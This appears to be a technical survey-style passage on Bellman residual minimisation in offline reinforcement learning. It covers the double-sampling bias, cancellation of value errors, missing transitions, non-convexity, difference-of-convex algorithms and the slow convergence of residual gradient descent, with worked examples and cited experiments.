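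Adding a state D with two actions shows how this bias can change a decision. "Stop" ends the episode with a reward of 0.2, and "go" leads to C with no reward. The dataset still has two records from A for each one from B and each one from C, plus any number of records of both actions at D. No transition leads into D, so the values of its two actions can match their targets exactly without increasing the residual elsewhere. The minimiser therefore assigns 0.2 to "stop" and 0.25 to "go", so its greedy policy chooses "go" and earns nothing instead of 0.2.

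This failure occurs even though the data are unlimited, the table can represent the true values exactly, every state-action pair is in the log and the minimisation is exact. It depends on the mix of records. If the log contained four records from C for each arrival at C from A, and the same ratio for B, the minimiser would give C a value of 0.1 and the greedy policy would correctly stop. A longer log with the original mix would leave C at 0.25. With a full table, the true residual has the same minimiser whatever the mix, as long as every pair appears.

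The same thing happens in the workshop. Suppose its log is unlimited and weights the four state-action pairs equally. Only running a good machine has a random outcome, so all the variance comes from that pair and is proportional to the squared gap between the best values of a good and a worn machine.

| State, action | Q∗ | Minimiser of the naive loss |
|---|---|---|
| good, run | 37.8 | 34.0 |
| good, repair | 34.0 | 30.6 |
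| worn, run | 29.9 | 31.5 |
| worn, repair | 31.0 | 27.6 |

The naive loss is 1.49 at Q∗, all of it variance, and 0.86 at the minimiser, of which 0.66 is squared residual and 0.20 is variance. The minimiser narrows the gap between the two states from 6.8 to 2.5, partly by overvaluing a worn machine that keeps running. Its greedy policy never repairs the machine, and so again loses 7.1 in value when the machine starts good and 11 when it starts worn.

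*A Generalized Projected Bellman Error for Off-policy Value Estimation in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports the bias in a five-state random walk with a table of values. Minimising the naive loss gives a value error of about 0.26, while the other objectives in the paper reach zero. The paper also partly defends the naive loss, because less variable targets can make the estimate less variable, and that might be worth some bias when the sample is small.

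An experiment by Piot and colleagues fits this defence. They minimised the residual with the biased single-sample estimate on 50 randomly generated Markov decision processes, each with 100 states, 5 actions and 5 possible next states per state-action pair, using logs of up to 1,000 transitions. The resulting policies were about as good as those from fitted Q-iteration and least-squares policy iteration, which alternates least-squares temporal-difference learning with greedy improvement. The quality of the residual-minimising policies also varied less from one log to another.

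The bias need not ruin a policy. But 1,000 transitions over 500 state-action pairs is an average of two per pair, so sampling error probably hides the bias. The actions in these processes also lead to nearby states, which may have had similar values. The experiment stops before there is enough data for unbiased methods to do better.

### When the log does not determine the residual

Estimating the variance term and subtracting it works when the learner uses a table and has many records of each state-action pair, because repeated visits show how much the next state varies. Most applications have too many states for that, and the learner sees each state only through its features. In that case, the log may not determine the true residual.

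In a variant of the split example, A is really two states, A1 and A2, and each episode starts in one of them with equal chance. A1 always leads to B and A2 always leads to C. The two states have identical features, so the learner has to give them one shared value. It still records A, then B or C equally often, then 1 or 0, so no statistical test on the recorded features can tell this process from the original one.

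The true residuals of the two processes still have different minimisers. In the original process, the true value function, (1/2, 1, 0), minimises the true residual. In the altered process every transition is deterministic, so the variance term is zero and the true residual equals the naive loss, whose minimiser is (1/2, 3/4, 1/4). A method that receives only features and rewards must give the same answer for both processes, so it is wrong about the residual's minimiser in at least one of them, however much data it has.

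This is a defect of the residual as an objective, not of logged data in general. In both processes, the true values of B and C are 1 and 0, and the best single value for A is 1/2. A learner could find all three by fitting each state's value to the total reward that followed it, because the noise in those totals does not depend on the fitted values. This works only when the policy being evaluated is the one that produced the log.

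In a large state space, the problem can remain even when the states are distinguishable. Suppose that A is a million distinct states, and that the function class contains just two candidates, (1/2, 1, 0) and (1/2, 3/4, 1/4), each giving all million states the value 1/2. The first candidate has the smaller true residual if each of these states leads to B or C at random, but the second does if half of them always lead to B and the other half always lead to C. If none of the million states appears twice in the log, the data cannot show which case holds.

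Duan and colleagues prove a general result. For any algorithm, number of states S and sample size n, there is a process with S states and one action, and a class of two functions, for which the algorithm's expected mean squared residual exceeds the better function's by at least a constant times min(1, √S/n). The square root fits the example, because among S equally likely states, repeats begin to appear when n reaches about √S, just as 23 people are enough for an even chance of a shared birthday. With 10^12 states, no algorithm can guarantee a small excess without well over a million records, even when choosing between only two functions.

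Duan and colleagues prove a bound without this dependence on S when each record has two independent next states. The bound requires no assumptions about the process and holds even if the function class is far from Q∗. With only one next state per record, they recover guarantees by also assuming completeness, which lets a second function estimate the variance.

The impossibility proof concerns the best function in a class that may not contain the true values. In the example with fixed transitions, neither candidate gives the correct values for the million states. If the class does contain Q∗, then Q∗ minimises the true residual, but its naive loss still includes the variance term, as the workshop shows.

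*Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations* (2026) gives this bias as a reason to use a loss in which the residual is not squared. Econometricians face a related difficulty when they infer preferences from records of people's choices over time. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) reviews four standard estimators for this purpose and concludes that, without a model of the transitions, none offers a single unbiased objective minimised at the true Q∗.

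### When the bias disappears

If the dynamics are deterministic, the recorded target is exact, so the variance term is zero, leaving only the gap that Piot and colleagues' theorem covers. Random rewards do no harm in this case because the variance of r that they add to the naive loss is the same for every Q, as in ordinary regression.

The size of the bias depends on how much the value of the next state varies. Suppose a good workshop machine wears out with probability 0.05 instead of 0.2. The minimiser of the naive loss still undervalues it, at 44.1 when its true value is 46.6, but the greedy policy now repairs worn machines and is optimal. The policy changes at a wear probability of about 0.105. A learner with only a log has no simple way to determine which side of such a threshold it is on, because that requires transition probabilities it doesn't have.

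## Small residuals with large value errors

Even with deterministic dynamics, where the variance term is zero, minimising the residual can produce values far from the truth. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, by Scott Fujimoto and colleagues, gives two reasons. Errors at successive states can cancel in the residual, even when the data contain every state-action pair. And if the data lack a state-action pair that the policy goes on to visit, infinitely many wrong value functions satisfy Bellman's equation on every recorded transition.

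Both problems already arise when a method estimates the value of a fixed policy π from data that another policy collected, as many batch methods must do repeatedly. With π fixed, there is no maximum over actions, and Q^π is the only correct answer.

### How errors cancel

Write Δ(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Q^π(s, a) for the value error of a learned function Q. Substituting Q = Q^π + Δ into the Bellman operator gives

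(T^πQ)(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[ Q^π(s', π(s')) + Δ(s', π(s')) ] = Q^π(s, a) + γ E[ Δ(s', π(s')) ]

where E averages over the next state s'. Subtracting this from Q(s, a) leaves

Q(s, a) − (T^πQ)(s, a) = Δ(s, a) − γ E[ Δ(s', π(s')) ]

The left side is the residual with its sign reversed, so its size is the same. It equals the value error at the current pair minus γ times the average value error one step later. If the two errors have the same sign, they largely cancel.

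In the workshop machine example, the guess was 17.8 too low for running a good machine and 19.0 too low for repairing a worn one. The error one step after running a good machine is therefore 18.0 on average, or 16.2 when discounted by 0.9. The residual is the difference between 17.8 and 16.2, about 1.6, even though the guess is wrong by almost half the true value.

With γ = 0.99, the effect is much stronger. Fujimoto and colleagues compare a function that is too high by exactly 1 everywhere with one that is wrong by +1 or −1 at random. Both have a value error of magnitude 1 at every state-action pair. The constant error gives an absolute residual of 1 − γ = 0.01. With random signs and deterministic dynamics, the absolute residual is 0.01 when two successive errors have the same sign and 1.99 when they differ, for an average of 1. A function that is too high by 100 everywhere also has an average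 absolute residual of 1.

A function with a larger value error can even have a smaller residual. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99, one function is too high by 100 everywhere, and another is off by 1.99 in every state, with random signs. The average absolute residual is 1 for the first and 1.99 for the second, so a learner comparing residuals would select the first, even though its value error is about fifty times larger.

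Small residuals can accompany large value errors because Bellman's equation compares each value with the next one. An error in how values change along a trajectory appears in the residual at full size, but an error in their overall level is multiplied by 1 − γ. If episodes end, the known value of zero at the end also helps to fix the level.

An error that is the same everywhere does not harm a greedy policy, because it leaves the ranking of actions unchanged. An error that is nearly constant within each part of the state space but differs between parts can change the ranking. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99 and one action at a junction leads permanently to a state that gives a reward of 0.5 per step, worth 50, while the other leads to a state that gives 0.45, worth 45. A value function that overvalues the worse state by 10 and passes this error back to the junction has a residual of 0.1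 at the worse state and zero everywhere else. Its greedy policy still chooses the worse state.

### How wide the range is

Let C be the largest absolute residual over all state-action pairs and D the largest absolute value error. By the cancellation formula, no residual can exceed D + γD, and no value error can exceed C + γD. Rearranging the two inequalities gives

C / (1 + γ) ≤ D ≤ C / (1 − γ)

A constant error reaches the upper limit, and two states that lead to each other, with errors of equal size and opposite sign, reach the lower one. At γ = 0.99, if the largest residual is 1, the largest value error can be anywhere from about 0.5 to 100. So of two functions, the one with the smaller residual is certain to have the smaller value error only if its residual is at least 199 times smaller. At γ = 0.9 the factor is 19.

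Fujimoto and colleagues state the same limits for averages over the policy's discounted visits, but there the upper limit can fail. Their proof assumes that one more step of the policy leaves the visit shares unchanged, which is not true of discounted visits from a starting state. In a long chain of distinct states with a single non-zero residual T steps from the start, the average value error is T + 1 times the average residual. This ratio exceeds the supposed maximum of 100 once T reaches 100. The limits do hold for a plain average over a complete episode, which is what the paper uses in practice.

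For that measurement, Fujimoto and colleagues used five simulated robots from MuJoCo, a deterministic physics simulator. For each robot they recorded one episode of 1,000 transitions under an expert policy and treated the last record as the end of the episode, so that no relevant transition was missing. They then trained neural networks to estimate the expert policy's values in three ways. Residual minimisation adjusts both sides of Bellman's equation. Fitted Q-evaluation regresses Q(s, a) onto r + γQ(s', π(s')), computing the target from a slowly updated copy of the network. Monte Carlo regression fits Q(s, a) to the discounted sum of the rewards that followed, without using Bellman's equation. The table gives the average absolute residual, followed by the average absolute value error, for three of the robots.

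| Robot | Residual minimisation | Fitted Q-evaluation | Monte Carlo regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.41 / 23.39 | 0.76 / 8.89 | 2.76 / 2.75 |
| Hopper | 0.07 / 5.54 | 0.12 / 1.13 | 0.36 / 0.50 |
| Ant | 0.42 / 16.02 | 0.20 / 0.33 | 0.14 / 0.15 |

Across all five robots, the value error was 38 to 77 times the residual for residual minimisation and 0.7 to 1.5 times the residual for Monte Carlo regression. Plots of the errors along each episode show that, under residual minimisation and fitted Q-evaluation, long runs of neighbouring states have errors of similar size and sign, which keeps residuals small even when the errors are large.

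With complete data and deterministic dynamics, the true value function is the only one with zero residual. All of the value error in the table therefore comes from the residual left at the end of training, which was only 0.42 for Ant. More training might have removed this residual, but its small size made it hard to tell that the values were still far off. On Ant, residual minimisation did not even reach the lowest residual of the three methods.

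*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a problem with a longer horizon. The test is a combination lock with up to 4,096 states in a row. Each state has two actions, one that moves the learner forward and one that sends it back to the start. The data cover every state and action evenly. One version of Q-learning computed its targets from the next state, and the other from the state 64 steps later. The two had similar errors relative to their own targets, but the one-step version had much larger errors relative to the true Q∗, and these grew with distance from the goal. Larger networks and lower learning rates helped little or not at all. Both versions learn a policy instead of evaluating a given one, and both use frozen targets, so small errors can also build up over many steps in methods that don't minimise the residual.

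A constant value error leaves a larger residual when the residual spans more steps. Over two steps, an error of 1 leaves a residual of 1 − γ², or 0.0199 at γ = 0.99, about twice the one-step figure. Biswas, Li and Zhu blend one-step and two-step residuals in *Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations*, partly for this stronger contraction. However, evaluating a policy other than the one that collected the data then requires products of two importance weights, which makes the estimate noisier. They treat the weak link between residual and value error as well known and caution that their method does not remove it automatically.

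### When a transition is missing

In Fujimoto and colleagues' smallest example, a state s0 leads to a state s1, every reward is zero, and there is one action. The true values are both zero. The log contains the transition from s0 to s1 but nothing recorded from s1. For any number C, set

Q(s0) = C and Q(s1) = C / γ

If Q(s0) = C and Q(s1) = C/γ, the residual on the only record is C − γ × C/γ = 0, while the value error at s0 is C. The residual is zero for every C, so minimising it does not favour C = 0 over C = 1,000. The opposite mismatch is also possible. If Q(s0) has its correct value of 0 and Q(s1) = −C/γ, the residual on the record is C.

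The same freedom exists in any process where following the policy can lead from a recorded pair to a missing one. With a table of values, one can give the missing pairs any values and solve Bellman's equation for the rest. A solution always exists, and each choice gives a different function with zero residual on the data. By the cancellation formula, Δ(s, a) equals γ times the average error one step later wherever the residual is zero, so the error at a missing pair carries back to the recorded pair, discounted by the time the policy takes to get from one to the other.

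*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* gives an example of this with engine replacement. An engine has low or high mileage, and the policy replaces it only when the mileage is high. The log covers every combination of state and action except replacing a high-mileage engine. The survey sets the value of that missing pair 10 too high and solves the Bellman equations for the other three. The residuals on those three pairs are zero up to rounding, but the value errors are 9.00 for keeping a high-mileage engine, 8.18 for keeping a low-mileage one and 7.36 for replacing a low-mileage one. The true values are only between 4 and 5.4.

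Recording more transitions under the old policy does not help if that policy never takes the missing action. When actions are continuous, such as the torques on a robot's joints, almost every action the learner needs is missing. If the old policy adds random noise to its actions, the probability that the log contains exactly the action π(s') at a recorded next state s' is zero. The Bellman residual for each record then depends on Q at a state-action pair in the data and Q at a pair outside it, and only the function class constrains the second value. A neural network tends to give similar actions similar values, but this is not guaranteed.

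### The experiments with noisy data

Fujimoto and colleagues tested how much this matters on the same five robots. The target policy was a deterministic expert, trained for three million steps with TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous actions. They collected one million transitions with this policy and another million at each of five noise levels from 0.1 to 0.5. At noise level 0.3, the data-collecting policy took a completely random action 30 per cent of the time and otherwise added noise with standard deviation 0.3 to the expert's action, where actions range from −1 to 1.

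Both methods used the same network (two hidden layers of 256 units) and the same training settings, including γ = 0.99. Fujimoto and colleagues computed the true value of a state-action pair by resetting the simulator to it and running the expert for 1,000 steps. They divided value errors by the expert's average true value, so an error of 0.50 is half that average. The residual in the table is the mean squared residual on test data.

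| Robot and data | Residual minimisation: residual | Value error | Fitted Q-evaluation: residual | Value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, expert's own data | 0.96 | 0.03 | 38.96 | 0.03 |
| HalfCheetah, noise 0.1 | 2.02 | 0.36 | 1375.71 | 0.13 |
| HalfCheetah, noise 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 144.04 | 0.25 |
| Hopper, noise 0.4 | 1.08 | 0.60 | 214.92 | 0.40 |
| Humanoid, expert's own data | 1.11 | 0.06 | 45.58 | 0.02 |
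| Humanoid, noise 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.63 | 483.69 | 0.10 |

Fitted Q-evaluation had a lower value error but a higher residual than residual minimisation on all 25 combinations of robot and noise level. Its value error ranged from 0.03 to 0.40, compared with 0.36 to 0.81 for residual minimisation. On HalfCheetah, raising the noise from 0.1 to 0.5 cut residual minimisation's residual from 2.02 to 0.09, while its value error rose from 0.36 to 0.50.

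Cancellation alone cannot explain these numbers. HalfCheetah's average true value is 1,382, so an error of 0.50 is about 690. A mean squared residual of 0.09 means the absolute residual averages at most 0.3. If the residual were equally small at all the pairs the expert goes on to visit, the value error could be at most 100 times as large, or 30. An error of 690 requires the absolute residual at those pairs to average at least 6.9, more than twenty times its average on the data.

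Fujimoto and colleagues also found that the values learned by residual minimisation were usually closer to the value of the data-collecting policy than to the expert's, and tended towards zero. When they used the method to evaluate a much weaker policy, taken from early in the expert's training, it produced the same value on the noisiest data as it had for the expert. This is a serious fault because a batch learner would use these values to decide which of two policies is better.

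The comparison may favour fitted Q-evaluation, because Fujimoto and colleagues copied their training settings from TD3 and a similar algorithm, both of which use slowly updated targets. Fitted Q-evaluation also diverged in several HalfCheetah runs at noise 0.1 and 0.2, and the researchers left those runs out of the averages. They argue, fairly, that this does not affect their conclusion about the residual, but the divergence still counts against fitted Q-evaluation when choosing between the two methods. Neither point explains how residual minimisation reached such low residuals with such inaccurate values. The simulator is deterministic, so there is no variance bias, and the optimiser did lower the loss.

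### Why a frozen target does better

Fujimoto and colleagues attribute the gap to what each method can adjust. For each record, residual minimisation can lower its loss by moving either the prediction Q(s, a) towards the target r + γQ(s', π(s')) or the target towards the prediction. When the log has no record of (s', π(s')), no other term in the loss counteracts the second adjustment. Fitted Q-evaluation holds the target fixed and changes only the prediction, so the value of an unrecorded pair changes only as a side effect of fitting the network to the recorded pairs.

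This makes fitted Q-evaluation dependent on how well the network generalises, as the two-state example shows. Suppose s0 and s1 have separate entries in a table, starting at 0 and 10, with γ = 0.99. Gradient descent on the residual moves both entries and stops at about 5.0 and 5.05. Fitted Q-evaluation, with its frozen target, never changes Q(s1) and stops at 9.9 and 10. Both results have zero residual, but fitted Q-evaluation ends further from the correct value of zero. If the function class forces the two states to share one value, each round of fitted Q-evaluation multiplies that value by 0.99, so it shrinks towards zero.

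Fujimoto and colleagues prove that one exact round of fitted Q-evaluation reduces the largest value error on the recorded pairs if and only if the error in the target's next-state values, averaged over the next state, is less than 1/γ times that largest error. At γ = 0.99, the next-state error can be only about 1 per cent larger than the largest error on the data. This may explain why performance declines as the noise grows and the recorded actions move away from the expert's.

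*Probing Implicit Bias in Semi-gradient Q-learning* (Yin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) shows that the two kinds of training can reach different solutions from the same incomplete data. Its example has four states and two actions, and every action has a reward of −0.1. Next-state values are computed using the best next action instead of a fixed policy. The Q-function has one coefficient per action, multiplied by a number that describes the state. When the dataset contains one record of each action in the same state, the residual loss has two exact minima. At one of them, the values of the two actions are −0.22 and −0.42. At the other they are 0.02 and 0.22, which cannot be the true values because no reward is positive.

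Gradient descent on the residual can settle at either minimum. Yin and colleagues let it settle at the impossible one, then switched to updates that treat the target as fixed. The loss rose for a while as training left that minimum, and training then settled at the other one. They saw the same behaviour with a neural network of 100 units. In this example, a backup near the impossible solution multiplies any deviation from it by 1.45, while a backup near the other solution multiplies the deviation by 0.55, so repeated backups move away from the first and towards the second. Training with a fixed target can still fail, and it diverged from another starting point.

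With very little data, the advantage can disappear. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* compares the two approaches in a model of saving and investment with 4,795 feasible state-action pairs. The log holds 2,000 transitions from the optimal policy, which cover only 11 of those pairs. Over ten runs, residual minimisation reached an average loss of 0.00014 on the data, about 1,500 times lower than the frozen-target method's 0.209. The average value errors over all pairs were 7.38 and 7.31 respectively, a difference well within chance, and the greedy policies agreed with the optimal one in only 6 to 8 per cent of states. This test is less clean than the robot experiments because productivity in the model changes at random, which adds the bias from single next states, and because the targets use the best next action. But with no data on 99.8 per cent of the pairs, neither method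 had much to generalise from.

### When a small residual does bound the value error

Jiang and Xie's telescoping bound limits the error in the average value at the starting states when the data cover the policy's visits. Limiting the error at individual pairs requires more coverage. *Schrödinger–Föllmer Actor–Critic* (2026) contains a short proof. As in the telescoping argument, the value error at a pair is the discounted sum of the residuals along the policy's path. Suppose that one draws a starting pair from a distribution ν and follows π, and that at every step, including the start, each pair is at most C times as likely as it is in the data. Then

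‖Q − Q^π‖_ν ≤ √C / (1 − γ) × ‖T^πQ − Q‖_μ

The data must therefore cover every starting pair where an accurate value matters, as well as what the policy does afterwards. Jiang and Xie draw the same distinction for function classes with more structure. With linear features and Bellman completeness, estimating only a policy's average value requires data that cover a single direction, the policy's average feature vector. Learning a function that is accurate across a whole distribution of pairs requires data that cover all the feature directions that arise when the policy is followed from those pairs.

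In the robot experiments, the ratio C is infinite at every non-zero noise level, because the data never contain the expert's exact actions. The observed error still indicates how much larger the residual became away from the data. In HalfCheetah at noise 0.5, C would have to be at least 530 for the bound to be consistent with that error.

*Revisiting Bellman Errors for Offline Model Selection* (Zitovsky, de Marchi and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar bound to argue that researchers abandoned the residual too soon. Earlier poor results may reflect inaccurate estimates of the residual, narrow data, or candidate functions whose residuals were all too large for the bound to be informative. The paper's guarantee requires every state-action pair to have at least some minimum probability in the data, so it is consistent with the robot results, where that requirement fails. For linear function classes,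 Lee and Yang also cite small examples from Scherrer in which minimising the residual gives better values than temporal-difference learning, and others in which it gives worse ones.

Data from the policy being evaluated meet the coverage requirement almost automatically, because the policy actually took the action π(s') at each next state, and the following record constrains that action's value. On the expert's own data, residual minimisation had value errors of 0.16 or less on all five robots. Fujimoto and colleagues also compared 60 functions per robot, all trained by residual minimisation on data with different amounts of noise. The correlation between residual and value error was 0.74 to 0.99 when measured on the expert's own data, but negative for every robot, between −0.46 and −0.83, when measured on data with noise 0.1.

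So the residual is a usable objective when the data come from the policy being evaluated. On such data, however, the learner can also fit Q directly to the rewards that followed each action, as Monte Carlo regression does. In the tests with a million transitions from the expert, residual minimisation reached the lowest residuals but typically had higher value errors than either Monte Carlo regression or fitted Q-evaluation. The ordering was the same with 50,000 transitions, and with ten times as much training.

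## Non-convexity and slow convergence in residual minimisation

Suppose the dynamics are deterministic, the log contains every state-action pair, and the function class contains Q∗, so that none of the problems described so far arises. Q∗ is then the only function with zero residual, so minimising the residual is the right aim. But the maximum over next actions can leave the learner stuck at a function with a bad greedy policy, and even without the maximum, gradient descent on the residual can be very slow.

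### How the maximum creates local minima

When a learner evaluates a fixed policy with linear features, the squared Bellman residual is a convex quadratic function of the coefficients, so any local minimum is also a global one. Searching for a policy puts a maximum over actions inside the square, which makes the objective non-convex.

In a small example with discount factor 0.9, state x has one action, which gives reward −1 and leads to state y. At y, action a gives reward −2 and action b gives reward 0, and both end the episode. The function class has one coefficient θ, with Q(x) = θ, Q(y, a) = 2θ and Q(y, b) = 0, so all three values are correct at θ = −1. The dataset contains ten transitions from x and one for each action at y. The absolute Bellman residual is |θ + 1 − 0.9 max(2θ, 0)| for each transition from x, |2θ + 2| for action a and 0 for action b.

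| θ | Residual of each record from x | Residual of the costly action | Total over the log | Greedy action at y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | free |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 12 | tie |
| 1.25 | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 | costly |
| 2 | 0.6 | 6 | 12 | costly |

The total residual decreases as θ moves away from 0 in either direction. A learner that starts above zero and only takes steps that reduce the total ends at θ = 1.25, a local minimum that is not global, where its greedy policy incurs a penalty of 2 with no benefit. Squaring the residuals gives a curve of the same shape, with this local minimum at θ = 0.38.

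Lee and Yang describe this geometry for linear features in general. Their objective is half the sum of squared residuals over all state-action pairs, with T∗ computed exactly. For each policy π, the coefficients that make π greedy form a cone with flat sides, and inside that cone the objective is a single quadratic function. In the example, the cones are the two half-lines on either side of zero. At a boundary between cones the slope can jump, so the gradient may not exist. Lee and Yang therefore use the Clarke subdifferential, which is the set of all weighted averages of the neighbouring pieces' gradients. A point is stationary if this set contains zero.

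When Q is stored as a table, Q∗ is the only stationary point, even though the objective is not convex. Inside a cone, the gradient is the vector of residuals multiplied by the transpose of γP_π − I, where P_π is the matrix of transition probabilities between state-action pairs under π. This square matrix is invertible whenever γ < 1, so the gradient is zero only if every residual is zero. By the same argument, if the data are a log of deterministic transitions with some pairs missing, every stationary point has zero residual on the recorded pairs, but many different functions meet this condition.

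With features, a stationary point has to satisfy only one equation per feature instead of one per state-action pair, so non-zero residuals can cancel each other out. The example has one coefficient and three state-action pairs. There can then be several stationary points, and Lee and Yang acknowledge that it is generally difficult to relate the policy at each of them to the optimal policy.

Their descent method moves against the shortest vector in the subdifferential, because moving against an arbitrary member may not reduce the objective, and it shrinks each step until the objective falls enough. Every limit point is stationary. If a matrix built from the features and the transition probabilities is also invertible, the stationary point solves a projected version of Bellman's equation. With a table, the method converges to Q∗, but more slowly than value iteration, which applies T∗ repeatedly.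 The method has an advantage when features replace the table, because projected value iteration may then diverge or have no solution to converge to.

Lee and Yang also study a smoothed objective that replaces max_b Q(s', b) with λ ln Σ_b exp(Q(s', b)/λ), where λ > 0 is a temperature. This objective is differentiable everywhere, so gradient descent with a small enough constant step drives its gradient towards zero. But it is still non-convex, and its solution differs from Q∗. With four actions, the smoothed maximum can exceed the true one by up to 1.39λ, which at γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.1 can make values up to 13.7 too high.

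With a tabular representation, the smoothed objective satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition on any bounded region, meaning that the squared gradient is at least a constant times the gap between the objective and its minimum. Such a function can be non-convex, but all its local minima are global, and gradient descent shrinks the gap exponentially. Two works on inferring rewards from logged behaviour rely on the same condition. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) proves it for a Bellman-error objective, with a constant proportional to the square of the smallest weight on any data point divided by the largest weight. Uneven weights therefore weaken the guaranteed rate.

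For linear models, *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* reduces the requirement on the function class to the features having full row rank on the data, so that the learner can change the value at any recorded pair without changing the others. The one-coefficient example does not meet this condition, and neither does any linear class with fewer features than distinct recorded pairs. The guarantees against false minima therefore apply mainly to learners flexible enough to fit each recorded value separately, which are also the ones that generalise least reliably to unrecorded pairs.

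### Solving a series of convex problems

Piot and colleagues (2014) use the fact that the objective is a difference of two convex functions. For each record i and linear features, define

g_i(θ) = Q_θ(s_i, a_i) − r_i

h_i(θ) = γ max_b Q_θ(s'_i, b)

The 2014 paper prints g_i with the reward added, but the residual requires subtracting it. The function g_i is linear apart from a constant, and h_i is convex because it is a maximum of linear functions. The absolute residual is

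|g_i − h_i| = 2 max(g_i, h_i) − (g_i + h_i)

Both terms on the right are convex, so the average absolute residual J is one convex function minus another. The same holds for squared residuals. Adding the same suitable function to g_i and h_i makes both non-negative and convex, and the identity (g − h)² = 2(g² + h²) − (g + h)² then writes each squared residual as a difference of convex functions.

The minimisation method, known as the difference of convex functions algorithm, replaces the subtracted function with a linear one at each iteration. Starting from θ_k, the learner finds the action b_i that is greedy at each recorded next state s'_i. In the subtracted part only, it replaces h_i with γQ_θ(s'_i, b_i), which is linear in θ. This leaves a convex problem, to minimise the average of

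2 max(g_i, h_i) − g_i − γQ_θ(s'_i, b_i)

and its solution is θ_{k+1}. The value of one fixed action never exceeds the maximum, so this convex function is never below J, and the two are equal at θ_k. Minimising it therefore cannot increase J.

Rearranging the expression shows what each iteration does. It equals

|g_i − h_i| + γ( max_b Q_θ(s'_i, b) − Q_θ(s'_i, b_i) )

which is the absolute residual plus a charge for moving away from the current greedy action. In the example, suppose the learner starts at θ = 1, where the costly action is greedy. At the correct answer, θ = −1, the charge is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 for each record from x, or 18 in total. The convex problem therefore has its minimum at 1.25, where the total is 4.5, and the next iteration stays there. Starting anywhere below zero, the algorithm reaches −1 in one iteration. At exactly zero the two actions tie, and the result depends on which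 one the learner picks.

For the absolute residual, both convex parts are piecewise linear, so the algorithm reaches a local minimum in a finite number of iterations as long as the iterates stay bounded. Piot and colleagues do not guarantee that it finds the global minimum, and they note that the result can depend heavily on the decomposition, the starting point and the method used to solve the convex problems.

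### What the experiments tested

Piot and colleagues used this algorithm to produce the residual-minimising policies in their comparison on 50 random processes. These policies did about as well as those from least-squares policy iteration and fitted Q-iteration, and varied less. The states of each process formed a 10 by 10 grid, and rewards ranged from −1 to 1. They drew 10 logs for each process. Every method stored its values in a table, and this algorithm started with all values at zero.

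The score was the value lost relative to the optimal policy, divided by the optimal policy's average absolute value. The published plot covers scores from 0.4 to 1.1, so every method lost at least about 40 per cent, even with the longest logs. The similar scores may therefore be mostly due to a shortage of data.

The results show that the algorithm can compete with standard methods on small, smooth problems with little data, but they give little evidence about non-convexity. The experiments did not compare the algorithm with plain gradient descent on the same objective or measure how far it ended from the global minimum. The table also removes the main source of false minima. By the argument above, there would be none with deterministic dynamics, and here they could arise only from the random next states and repeated records.

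In the published reviews, one reviewer also called the evaluation "very weak", because it used one artificial type of problem and the method did no better than competing methods. The paper did not report how much computation it takes to solve a sequence of convex problems, and another reviewer noted that it omitted the algorithms' settings. In reply, Piot and colleagues accepted that their results were limited, but said the test problems were representative of many others and the method was the main contribution.

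Piot and colleagues' 2016 paper includes the missing comparison with gradient descent, although its objective combines the residual with a term for imitating an expert. The processes were deterministic, again with 100 states, 5 actions and a tabular representation. Each method had 100 updates, which the difference-of-convex algorithm split evenly among 10 convex problems. When the log contained no rewards, the algorithm produced the better policy in 1,732 of 2,000 runs. When the log contained rewards, as in batch learning, its advantage was too small to draw a conclusion. Both methods started from the output of least-squares policy iteration in that test, so they had less to gain.

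Le Thi, Ho and Pham Dinh (2019), in *A unified DC programming framework and efficient DCA based approaches*, later developed the approach for large-scale batch problems with linear features.

### Why gradient descent is slow

A more common approach is to run gradient descent directly on the squared residual, which Baird called the residual gradient algorithm. For one record, let δ = r + γ max_b Q(s', b) − Q(s, a), and let b' be the action that attains the maximum. The temporal-difference update, which Q-learning uses, moves the coefficients by η δ ∇Q(s, a), where η is the step size, and so treats the target as fixed. The residual gradient update is

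η δ ( ∇Q(s, a) − γ∇Q(s', b') )

The extra term makes this a true gradient step. *Deep Residual Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that such algorithms converge to a local minimum under mild conditions, even with neural networks and data from another policy, where the temporal-difference update may diverge.

The residual gradient method is stable but converges more slowly than temporal-difference learning. If a single state always returns to itself and its value has error e, then δ = −(1 − γ)e, so each temporal-difference update multiplies the error by 1 − η(1 − γ). Each residual gradient update multiplies it by 1 − η(1 − γ)², with a second factor of 1 − γ because raising the value also raises the target. At γ = 0.99 and η = 1, halving the error takes 69 temporal-difference updates or 6,931 residual gradient updates.

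A larger step size would fix this slow convergence with one state, but not with two states that lead to each other. The residual scales equal errors at the two states by only 1 − γ, but scales equal and opposite errors by 1 + γ. The opposite errors make the algorithm unstable unless the step size η is below about 0.5, and at that step size the equal errors shrink very slowly. Halving them takes about 13,700 updates even at the best step size, compared with 69 for temporal-difference updates. A run that stops early can therefore leave both values far too high or far too low.

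Sharifnassab and Sutton (2023), in *Toward Efficient Gradient-Based Value Estimation*, measure this effect by the condition number, the ratio between the objective's steepest and shallowest curvature. The time gradient descent needs grows in proportion to it. In the two-state loop, it is ((1 + γ)/(1 − γ))², which is 81 at γ = 0.8 and 39,601 at γ = 0.99. For any process with a table of values, they prove that the condition number is at least

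(1 − γh)²/4 × min( 1/(1 − γ)², l² )

where l is the average episode length and h is the average probability that a state leads straight back to itself. At γ = 0.99, with episodes of at least 100 steps and h at most 0.1, this exceeds 2,000. For one 100-state process it exceeds 96 million. These results are for valuing a fixed policy, where the objective is convex, so the slowness is a separate problem from the false minima.

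Features can improve or worsen the condition number. Sharifnassab and Sutton found that, on a 200-state chain with random binary features, using fewer features improved the condition number but increased the value error at the minimum.

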